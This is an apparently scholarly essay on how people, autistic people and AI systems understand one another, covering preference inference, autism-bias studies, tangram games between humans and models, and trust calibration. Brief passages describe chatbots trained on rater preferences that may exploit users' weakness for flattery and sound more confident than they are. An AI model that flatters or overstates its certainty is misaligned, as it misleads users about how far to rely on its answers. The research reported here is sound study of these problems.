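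A model's description of itself is worth knowing because users may believe it. But such descriptions match models' behaviour so poorly that they are not a safe guide even to how a model will treat an upset user. To find out whether a chatbot responds well to distress, researchers would do better to send it distressed messages and examine the replies. The questionnaire has problems with people too. *Heartificial Intelligence* notes that current research challenges the use of such self-reports as a stand-in for the ability to share another person's feelings.

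### Why behaviour does not reveal what someone wants

Mary's story has a right answer because a Pringles can is opaque, but a guess about what someone wants is much harder to check. AI researchers have tried to build systems that infer people's goals from their behaviour, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants, even for an observer who knows exactly what that person would do in every possible situation.

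They describe a person in two parts. A reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. A planner, *p*, turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases, bad habits and lapses of attention. Together they produce a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

The observer sees only how a person behaves (π) and has to work out both what the person wants (*R*) and how they turn those wants into actions (*p*). This is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to name them.

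Suppose Omar buys a chocolate bar from the machine at work every afternoon. At least three descriptions fit:

| Omar is | Value of buying | Value of walking past | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Buys |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Buys |
| A creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Always buys, whatever the values | Buys |

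The rational Omar wants chocolate and gets it. The anti-rational Omar wants to avoid chocolate but reliably does the opposite of what he wants, so he gets it too. The third Omar wants nothing. An assistant should keep the machine stocked for the first Omar and unplug it for the second. Nothing the assistant does matters to the third.

The same construction works for any behaviour, however complicated. Assigning a value of 1 to whatever a person does in each situation and 0 to everything else makes them come out as perfectly rational. Reversing the signs and assuming they choose the lowest value makes them come out as anti-rational. More observation can't show which description is right, because all three already predict everything the person will ever do. Asking Omar doesn't strictly solve the problem either, since his answer is more behaviour, and the anti-rational Omar would presumably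 get that wrong too.

Nobody would take the anti-rational Omar seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, favours crude descriptions like this one. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description that fits Omar's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. All three crude descriptions can be produced by adding only a few instructions to that program, so they are among the simplest that fit.

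A realistic description of Omar has to be longer because it must specify which of his choices are mistakes and how large each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the size of that effect and the reason it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

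An AI system can't even use simplicity to tell a realistic description of a person from its exact opposite. A description that reverses all of Omar's values and also reverses the way he acts on them fits the same behaviour. It is longer only by the two reversals, but an assistant that accepted this description would work against everything Omar cares about.

The results about the crude descriptions and about opposites are proven, provided that the programming language used to measure length is reasonable. The claim that the realistic description is much more complex than the crude ones is only a conjecture. The argument for it is that human biases are intricate and that people have long failed to find a simple theory of them.

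To infer what people want from what they do, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Researchers have often assumed that people are rational apart from random slips. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If Omar buys chocolate on nine days out of ten, he is nine times as likely to buy it as to walk past, so the value of buying must be higher by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2.

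That inference is fine if Omar likes chocolate. If he is trying to give it up and keeps failing, the inference gets his preference backwards, and another year of watching him would make the estimate more precise but no more correct. Random slips cancel out over time, but people's mistakes are often systematic. It might be better to assume that people give in to temptations close at hand and choose more wisely from a distance. An observer who assumed this would give less weight to what Omar does in front of the machine and more to the mornings when he deliberately leaves his change at home. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that allowed for this kind of short-sightedness while inferring a person's preferences, but the assumption has to come from somewhere other than the person's behaviour.

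People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. If so, those assumptions may help explain why similar minds understand each other, and this explanation fits the mismatch account better than anything in the SimpleToM results. An observer without those assumptions could reason flawlessly and know everything Omar will ever do, but still not know what he wants.

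Language models probably have some of those assumptions. Human writing is full of people who regret what they bought, make excuses for their friends and break their resolutions, and a model that learns to continue such writing can pick up the assumptions by imitation rather than deduction. But when developers train a model to give the replies that raters prefer, they treat a preference as a sign of what is good for the user, much like an observer who takes Omar's purchases at face value. A rater who prefers flattery may value it, or may have a weakness for it that they would rather the chatbot didn't exploit, and the rating is the same in both cases.

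### Whose idea of normal

Shared assumptions also vary between groups. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A model that learns its assumptions from human writing and ratings will mostly learn those of the people who wrote and rated the most, so it may understand some people better than others.

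*Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 very short dialogues. In each one, the second speaker answers in a direct or literal way that is common among autistic people. For example, one person asks whether the other has checked if there are any tickets left, and the other replies that they have. In another dialogue, someone remarks that a man's words cut like a knife, and the other person asks if anyone is bleeding. In a third, someone is thinking of taking up photography, and the other person replies that their painting phase didn't last and that they shouldn't get their hopes up. GPT-4o wrote the first drafts of the dialogues, and three autistic people, one of them a co-author, revised them.

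The researchers then asked GPT-4o who needed to improve their communication: the first speaker, the second, both or neither. They repeated the question with a note that one speaker was autistic, with an instruction to take a "neurodiversity-informed stance", and with both. The table gives the percentage of dialogues in which GPT-4o named only the direct speaker:

| Dialogue | No context | Autism mentioned | Neurodiversity mentioned | Both mentioned |
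|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect request | 69 | 46 | 37 | 12 |
| Figure of speech | 76 | 44 | 9 | 1 |
| Blunt remark | 77 | 70 | 60 | 53 |

Some of this criticism was reasonable. "Yes, I checked" does little to help someone who wants a ticket, and the remark about photography would discourage almost anyone. Haroon and colleagues did not compare GPT-4o with human judges, so it may be no harsher than an ordinary non-autistic reader. But the person who asked about the tickets could also have said what they wanted to know. GPT-4o almost never blamed the first speaker or both speakers. It treated the misunderstanding as one person's fault, which Milton objected to.

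The figures in the last column look much better but are hard to interpret. An instruction to take a neurodiversity-informed stance more or less tells the model which answer the researchers want, so the change may reflect compliance with the instruction more than understanding. Some of GPT-4o's explanations support this. When told only that one speaker was autistic, it sometimes reasoned that the first speaker might be the autistic one and so need a fuller answer, and it still blamed the second speaker. With the neurodiversity instruction alone, it sometimes cited respect for differences as a reason for the direct speaker to be less direct.

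The tenant could run into the same problem even if she isn't autistic. Her sentence about three weeks without a boiler was deliberately blunt, and GPT-4o was most persistent in criticizing blunt remarks, regardless of the prompt.

*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, to play four students working on a group assignment in a virtual world. One of the four was autistic, and the others knew it. After each conversation, the model answered interview questions in character. Across 120 simulations, the non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58 per cent of conversations with the autistic student and 43 per cent of those with each other.

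Each simulation had only one autistic character, so no two autistic characters ever talked to each other. Mixed pairs did worse than non-autistic pairs, but this could reflect either a mismatch or a model that regards autistic people as difficult company for anyone.

The other answers support that interpretation. The autistic characters blamed difficulties on their partner's being non-autistic in 76 per cent of conversations, whereas the non-autistic characters blamed their partner's autism in only 35 per cent. The non-autistic characters also said that they had treated the autistic student differently in 77 per cent of conversations, usually by being especially patient or supportive. The autistic characters hardly noticed this, rating how differently they had been treated at about 2 out of 10 and how well they had been treated at about 9. In these stories the autistic student struggles,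 the others make allowances, and everyone is satisfied, whereas Milton's account of autistic people's everyday experience is much more negative.

The two models' responses seem to differ on who should make the effort, since GPT-4o's advice was for the direct speaker to improve, while GPT-4o-mini's had the non-autistic students do the accommodating. Both models' responses place the problem with the autistic person. Both models date from 2024 and come from the same developer, so other models may respond differently.

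Neither study measured whether a model understands autistic people less accurately than it understands others. They recorded the model's judgments and stories, which can't be checked against correct answers. Researchers could test accuracy directly by borrowing the method that Long and colleagues used with recorded job interviews. They could give a model transcripts from autistic and non-autistic speakers who had privately reported their thoughts, then count how often it guessed each group's thoughts correctly.

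For now, the nearest evidence comes from people who use these systems. Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, collected about 55,000 posts and comments from Reddit communities for autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety, written between November 2022 and January 2024, and analysed 1,653 of them closely. Some users complained that ChatGPT's replies were too neurotypical and missed the way they think. They rewrote their prompts by trial and error until the answers suited them better, then shared the results. People who post about a chatbot are not a random sample of those who use it, so the study doesn't show how common the complaint is. Their complaints still count against Camden's suggestion that neurodivergent people and AI find each other easy to understand, at least as a general rule.

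Other users in the same communities valued ChatGPT as a translator between neurodivergent and neurotypical people. They asked it to explain what had happened in a social situation or to give a message the right tone. These two reactions are compatible, because someone can find it very useful to have a model explain the majority conventions it has learned, but tiresome when it applies those conventions to them unasked.

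## Matched and mixed pairs of humans and AI systems

People and AI systems misread each other, but, as with autism, we can't tell from errors in mixed pairs whether the cause is a mismatch or a weakness on one side. The four-cell test can separate the two, with humans and AI systems as the two kinds. If the cause is a mismatch, two AI systems should understand each other better than either understands a human, whereas if AI systems are generally weak at understanding others, two of them should be the worst pair.

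### Describing shapes to a partner

The closest test so far comes from Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. They used tangrams, figures made of simple geometric pieces that look vaguely like people. One partner described a figure and the other picked it out of a grid of ten. Both then saw whether the choice was right and swapped roles. Each pair played five blocks of ten turns. The AI player was GPT-5, and the AI pairs were two copies of it. Nobody told the 109 human players what kind of partner they had. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

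| | Human pairs | AI pairs | Mixed pairs | Matched minus mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 81 | 56 | 54 | 29 |
| Last block | 93 | 99 | 70 | 52 |

The last column counts the mixed score twice because the partners took turns in both roles. In the first block, AI pairs did hardly better than mixed pairs, so perhaps one weak partner was enough to spoil a game. By the last block, AI pairs were beating human pairs, so that explanation no longer works. GPT-5 could describe these figures and recognise them from descriptions, but only when its partner was another GPT-5. The advantage of matched pairs was about 26 points per cell. In the 2020 autism chains, it was about an eighth of the maximum score, and it disappeared in the replication.

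Human pairs mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater", and cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. AI pairs relied much more on geometry, used nearly 60 words, and hardly shortened their descriptions. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they told GPT-5 to use brief analogies and shorten them as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59 per cent of its partners took it for a human, compared with 12 per cent before. Partners also rated it as more helpful and adaptable. But accuracy in mixed pairs rose only slightly and stayed far below that of human pairs, so wordiness was not the main obstacle. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to start with compatible ways of interpreting the figures.

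Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found a similar pattern but drew a different conclusion. One partner described 12 baskets in order, and the other had to find and arrange them. The two could chat freely and kept the same roles for four rounds, so mixed pairs in which the human gave the descriptions can be separated from those in which the AI did. The AI player was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, and each condition had 17 to 32 pairs.

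Human pairs improved from 80 per cent accuracy to over 90, while AI pairs fell from 92 to 77. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 points a round. When a person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other pairing and did not improve. Taken together, the matched pairings were therefore ahead from the start, and by the fourth round their combined lead was at least 45 points.

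Zeng and colleagues nevertheless blame a deficit, an inability to build on what partners have already established, because GPT-5.2 did not improve even with a copy of itself. Some of its failures were plain errors, such as sometimes describing the baskets in the wrong order, which would mislead anyone. But its accuracy fell much faster with people than with its own copies, so a deficit and a mismatch may both have contributed. The deficit may also depend on the settings, since AI pairs finished at 92 per cent or higher in a few extra games with reasoning switched on.

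Two copies of a model might do well together because they learn from each other or because they start out alike. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by comparing tangram games between 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with games between 42 human pairs. They then created false pairs by matching one pair's description of a shape with another pair's description of the same shape at a similar stage. Human partners shared more words with each other than with people from other pairs, while GPT-5 copies shared just as many words with copies they had never played with as with their partners. The GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds, using about 129 words a round compared with 21 for the human pairs.

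The shared words are evidence of shared statistics, and only the success rate is relevant to understanding. The result still fits the mismatch account, which says that similar minds understand each other because they are similar. It resembles an extreme form of simulation theory, since a copy doesn't have to learn anything about its partner if its own first interpretation is the one its partner intended.

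Mixed pairs can succeed. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), human pairs, AI pairs and mixed pairs all learned to communicate in an artificial language. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), two models used such a language, in which a word like "sunupitite" stood for a combination of shape, colour and number. Two players may disagree about whether a tangram looks like a dancer or a stack of triangles, but they are unlikely to disagree about whether three shapes are blue. A mismatch may therefore matter mainly when a message is open to interpretation, such as "clean up this letter".

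### Whether AI systems are one kind

Two copies of a model are far more alike than two human strangers. A closer human comparison might be someone reading her own notes. If all AI systems count as one group, models from different makers should understand each other too.

Zeng and colleagues tried this with at most two games for each combination. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro started at 92 or 83 per cent, depending on which model did the describing, and finished at 50 per cent either way. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 started at 25 or 33 per cent, much lower than the 85 per cent GPT-5.2 achieved when it first described baskets to people. If that result holds up, GPT-5.2 had more in common with a human stranger than with Claude, at least for talking about baskets. But they report no games between two copies of Claude, so Claude may just have been bad at the task.

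AI systems look much more alike in what they prefer. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), five models chose between pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by a model. The texts described 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. When GPT-4 had written the model's version, the models chose it 89 per cent of the time for products, 78 for papers and 70 for films. People chose it 36, 61 and 58 per cent of the time. Only 13 people judged the texts, so the human figures are rough, but the gap for products is very large.

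*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the same data to test whether each model preferred its own writing, extending the four-cell calculation to five kinds. For products, models chose their own text 78.8 per cent of the time and other models' text 77.5 per cent of the time. Across all three sets of texts, the advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The data would probably have revealed an advantage of 3.4 points or more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which come from the same maker, showed no particular preference for each other's text either.

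In this experiment, the models behaved like a single group with shared preferences. But preferring a text doesn't mean understanding it better, so the result is closer to rapport than to comprehension. Żatuchin also describes an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models did favour passages they had written themselves. Those passages restated what the model already believed, so the models may have favoured them for that agreement rather than for their style.

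*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) discusses an effect of similarity between models, first reported by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers. The numbers contained no reference to cats, but the second model sometimes favored cats too. They found that traits passed between models built on the same base, but not between models with different bases.

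This suggests that models with a common base are alike in a way that models in general are not. But training changed the second model's parameters, which ordinary conversation does not do. The second model did not work out what the first one meant. The effect may also depend on the training method, as the 2026 paper's title claims. LoRA adjusts a model with little computation by training a small set of added values.

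### Stories passed between models

Several teams have had language models play Telephone, as the autism researchers did with people. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) used stories from earlier studies of human retelling. ChatGPT-3 favoured the same kinds of material as people, including negative events, threats, social information and details that fit gender stereotypes. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* links this to the human writing in the model's training data. If a model and a person tend to repeat the same details, mixing them in a chain should do less harm to the story.

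Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. The models had to rephrase, continue or take inspiration from each text. The researchers measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length at every step, then tested how well the starting value of each property predicted the final one. If it predicted nothing, the texts had all drifted to the same value. This drift was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length. But models can drift towards the same polite style without understanding each other, so this result is also evidence of shared statistical tendencies rather than mutual understanding.

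In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a news item about library renovations through chains of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash. On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The researchers had asked each copy to share "the important parts", so the losses don't necessarily show poor communication between copies. A copy that left out the result of a council vote may have understood it but judged it unimportant. In the follow-up studies, people rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

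These experiments cover only AI–AI pairs. The experiments that mix people and models study creativity, which is not a measure of understanding, because someone who misunderstands a story can still add something original to it. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared human, AI and half-and-half networks in which each participant elaborated on a neighbour's story. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) gave a person one of four jobs (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) and left the rest to AI.

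### Teams of agents and teams with people

Developers also assign tasks to teams of language-model agents, and these teams often fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises a study by Cemri and colleagues (2025), who collected more than 1,600 records of agents working in seven systems and identified 14 types of failure. Some were breakdowns between agents, and others came from the system's design or from poor checking. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier version of the study, covering 150 tasks, in which clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to solve the problem.

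Similar agents evidently don't always work well together. But these studies classify failures without testing human or mixed teams on the same tasks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often agents misunderstand each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that agent teams often fail as human teams do, but that some failures may be more common because models think differently from people. If so, those failures would come from a weakness the agents share rather than a mismatch between them.

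There is much more research on people working with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

A mismatch could explain that loss, but one of the studies they discuss suggests a different cause. Participants used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI system that was always 73 per cent accurate. They scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the system when spotting fake hotel reviews, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the system when identifying birds. The system was just as unlike a human in both tasks. Vaccaro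 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

The meta-analysis compares each team with its individual members, not with pairs of humans or pairs of AI systems, so it can't supply the missing results for those pairs. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, which is much simpler than a conversation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found tentative evidence of better results when people were told whether their answers were right. This fits the mind-space theory's suggestion that people can learn to read an unfamiliar partner with practice.

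### An experiment that could decide

A better test could use a task like the tenant's. Each sender would receive a rough letter and a private, randomly chosen list of sentences to keep and changes to make. The sender would then have 20 words to tell the receiver what to do. The score would be the proportion of the list that the receiver carried out. Because the list is random, two copies of a model that like smooth, formal letters would gain nothing from their shared taste. The word limit would prevent AI pairs from succeeding just by writing long messages, and would leave the receiver something to work out.

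The study would pair people and AI models from several makers in every combination of sender and receiver. They would work in pairs rather than chains, because one poor retelling in a chain lowers every later score. Half would know what kind of partner they had, to show how much the results depend on beliefs about AI. Some receivers would get requests written for someone else, as in Wang and colleagues' false pairs. If these receivers scored just as high, success would not depend on partners getting used to each other.

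Human participants would rate their comfort and how well they felt understood, but these ratings would not count towards the score. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also records effort and shared vocabulary. Both are useful, but shared vocabulary can't measure understanding, because the copies of GPT-5 shared vocabulary with partners they had never interacted with.

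The experiment would need many models. Żatuchin estimates that a study of five models with 200 trials per cell would have a 66 per cent chance of detecting a five-point advantage for a model's own text. Increasing the trials to 3,000 would raise that chance to 85 per cent, while using ten models would raise it to 92 per cent. These figures are for preferences, but the reasoning should also apply to this experiment, since extra trials can't cancel out the peculiarities of a pair of models.

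Here are three invented sets of results:

| | Two humans | Two copies of a model | Two models, same maker | Two models, rival makers | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and AI are two kinds | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| AI systems are weaker communicators | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Each model is its own kind | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If models understood others from the same maker but not those from rival makers, each maker's models would be a separate kind. Real results would probably combine several of these patterns, and how well humans understand AI might differ from how well AI understands humans, as the two directions did with the baskets.

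The tangram results are hard to explain by weakness alone. But an experiment that uses only copies of one model can't distinguish the first row from the third, which differ only when different models are paired. The few games between rival models favour the third row. If further experiments confirm it, mismatch will be as much a problem between AI systems as between AI systems and people. The tenant might then learn to read one chatbot very well but have to start again when she switched to another.

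## Calibrated trust between unlike minds

A tenant needs a way to judge how far to rely on each new chatbot she uses. Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with how reliable a partner is on the task. If her chatbot nearly always gets spelling right but often gets housing law wrong, her trust is calibrated when she accepts its spelling corrections and looks up the law herself.

A person can have calibrated trust in a chatbot they dislike, and can like a chatbot or feel rapport with it without any view about whether its answers are right. Willingness to use a chatbot is also distinct from trust, since it makes sense to use a barely trusted source if its answers are quick to check. Answers to a survey question such as "Do you trust AI?" could reflect trust, liking, rapport or willingness to use it.

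### Measuring calibration

Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a set of answers into groups by how confident someone was in each one. Within each group, they take the difference between the average confidence and the proportion of answers that were right, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. They then average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

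ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |confidence − accuracy|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group, *N* is the total number of answers, and Σ means summing over the groups.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It assigns each answer a 60 per cent probability of being right, which is its internal confidence, so all the answers fall into one group and the model's expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.60 − 0.60|, or zero. But the answers are so fluent that users expect 80 per cent of them to be right, so the users' ECE is |0.80 − 0.60|, or 0.20.

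Users who underestimate how often an AI system is wrong can lose time by not checking its answers. For example, checking an answer might take 10 minutes, and acting on a wrong one might waste 40. If users expect 20% of answers to be wrong, they expect to lose an average of 8 minutes per unchecked answer, so they don't check. If 40% are actually wrong, they lose an average of 16 minutes, 6 more than checking would have taken.

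A low expected calibration error (ECE) is not enough for calibrated trust. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of easy questions right and 30 per cent of hard ones, and a user asks equal numbers of each. If she expects a 60 per cent chance of a right answer on every question, her ECE is zero, because 60 per cent is the model's overall accuracy. But she can't tell which answers to doubt, and will waste time checking the easy ones.

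Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, using the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The user who expects 60 per cent every time scores 0.5. A model whose confidence was 90 per cent on the easy questions and 30 per cent on the hard ones would score about 0.81.

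### What models know and what people think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both gaps with 301 people. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Participants could not see the model's internal confidence. The researchers calculated that confidence for the multiple-choice questions from the probabilities the model gave to the four options. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

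The models' confidence was much better calibrated than the participants' and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs between 0.59 and 0.60, not far above guessing. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better.

The participants' overconfidence may be partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, so the sample contained unusually many that were hard for the models. Someone whose expectations were right for everyday questions would have looked overconfident on this sample. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the sample included plenty of both.

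In a second experiment, the models gave explanations of different lengths and expressed different degrees of certainty. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations, which had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, and 0.57 with only a short sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

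People did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt: they were least confident when the model wrote that it was not sure and most confident when it wrote that it was sure. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where it happened to match. Both gaps narrowed, although this was a simulation rather than a test of people using such a model.

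Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' calibration without improving their answers, because they knew when to doubt the model but not what to answer instead. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answer after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. A warning would be more useful to the tenant, because she could look up the law.

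The study included no explanations written by people, who can also bluff convincingly, so it doesn't show that people read AI systems worse than they read each other. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may sound too sure because developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Another possible reason is that once a model has given an answer, it tends to produce text that supports it. If the first reason is right, much of the gap comes from how developers train models, and they could narrow it without making models more like people.

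The models in this study are old, and newer ones are right more often. Higher accuracy could shrink the calibration gap without improving discrimination. If a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time and its users always expect 95 per cent, their expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but they still cannot tell which five answers in a hundred are wrong.

### Ease of conversation

People may also judge a partner's reliability by how well the conversation is going, though autism research gives some reason not to. In the large replication by Crompton and colleagues, rapport was highest in the non-autistic chains, but the type of chain made no significant difference to how much information people passed on. Rapport would therefore have been a misleading guide to which type of chain would keep most of the story. This is a comparison between groups, so the pairs who got on best may still have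 communicated best.

Applying this to AI is an inference, because Crompton and colleagues studied only people, and passing on a story accurately is not the same as giving correct answers. The tangram games offer more direct support. When GPT-5 wrote shorter messages, its human partners rated it as more helpful and adaptable, but they chose the right figure barely more often. The inference may even be stronger for chatbots than for people, because developers train chatbots to give answers that people like, so a pleasant conversation may show only that the training worked.

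### Telling people what they are talking to

If people misjudge a partner because they are wrong about what kind of mind it has, telling them should help. Researchers have tested this with autistic people and with AI, and disclosure tends to have opposite effects on how people feel about the partner in the two cases.

Sasson and Morrison (2019), in *First impressions of adults with autism improve with diagnostic disclosure*, asked 215 non-autistic observers to rate 40 adults, some autistic and some not. They rated the autistic adults less favourably overall, but more favourably when they knew the diagnosis than when they had no label. Observers who knew more about autism also formed better impressions of the autistic adults. But non-autistic adults also got better ratings when the researchers falsely described them as autistic. Greater accuracy can't explain that result, so the label may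 have made observers more forgiving.

*Disclosing an autism diagnosis improves ratings of candidate performance in employment interviews* reports that average ratings of autistic candidates' confidence rose from 1.54 to 2.98 when raters knew the diagnosis. Ratings of the candidates' knowledge rose from 1.95 to 3.29, although a diagnosis is not evidence of how much a candidate knows. Perhaps raters had marked down good answers because of an unusual delivery and listened more carefully once they knew the diagnosis, or perhaps they were being kind. Finding out would require a separate test of the candidates' knowledge.

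An explanation can help more directly with understanding. *Perceptions of Behaviors Associated with ASD in Others* found that giving a diagnosis with a brief explanation of autism increased people's empathy and their ratings of warmth and competence. It suggests that the behaviour itself matters less than not knowing the reason for it. If Maya learned that Tom is autistic, she might be less sure that he would normally soften a correction, and so less likely to read "That is wrong" as hostile. But many autistic people are not blunt. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* warns that disclosure may increase liking without increasing empathy, and could even make people less accurate if they rely on a stereotype instead of listening.

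The replication of the story chains doesn't settle whether disclosure makes people more accurate. Crompton and colleagues' Bayes factors for disclosure were inconclusive, and those for the factual text slightly favoured a model that included it (by about 2.4 to 1).

People usually feel worse about a supportive message when it is labelled as coming from AI. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from a person or an AI system. Each reply was labelled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. The AI replies made participants feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found the same effect of labelling in nine studies with 6,282 people. All the replies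 came from AI, but people rated them as less empathic and supportive when the label said so. The difference came mostly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. People also found a reply less empathic when they suspected that a person had used AI to help write it.

The penalty does not always cancel the advantage of the AI's writing. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that when the labels in Yin and colleagues' study were accurate, people felt equally heard by humans and AI. In the four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between human and AI replies. Participants chose a human more often, but when they chose AI, they rated its replies higher and thought more effort had gone into them. If effort means giving up time for someone,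 crediting the AI with more of it is the same mistake as reading goodwill into a chatbot's offer to redraft a letter.

Labelling a speaker as autistic and labelling one as an AI may have opposite effects because, without a label, people assume they are dealing with a non-autistic person. Under that assumption, an autistic stranger's flat voice or blunt remark looks like coldness, and a chatbot's "I'm so sorry" looks like concern. Correcting the assumption therefore improves people's impression of the stranger but worsens their impression of the chatbot. The analogy holds this far because both errors come from misjudging the speaker.

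The analogy between autistic people and AI systems is weaker when it comes to disclosure. Telling people that someone is autistic often makes encounters go better, and can correct an unfair judgment. Telling people that a kind message came from an AI takes away some of its comfort. That loss may be justified, because part of the value of a kind message is that somebody spent time on it. If nobody did, the AI label can correct an overgenerous judgment of the message.

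Labels that name AI as the source are not much use for calibrating trust. In two studies, they lowered trust without indicating which headlines or advice deserved it. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested 4,976 people in the US and UK and found that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathic when the label named AI as its author, and that adding a human co-author to the label didn't help.

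In the worked example, a label might lower users' expectations from 80 per cent to 60. Their ECE would fall to zero, but they still could not tell the easy questions from the hard ones. A statement about a particular answer, such as "I am not sure", can help them do so if it tracks the model's real confidence.

### Feeling empathy and expressing it

Labels matter partly because people treat a sympathetic message as a sign that the sender feels sympathy. That sign is unreliable even among humans. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to comfort a language model playing a person in trouble, such as someone who had lost a job or had a relative with cancer. Each participant had three conversations. Other language models scored the participants' messages for three helpful habits, including acknowledging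 the partner's feelings, and three unhelpful ones, including giving unsolicited advice.

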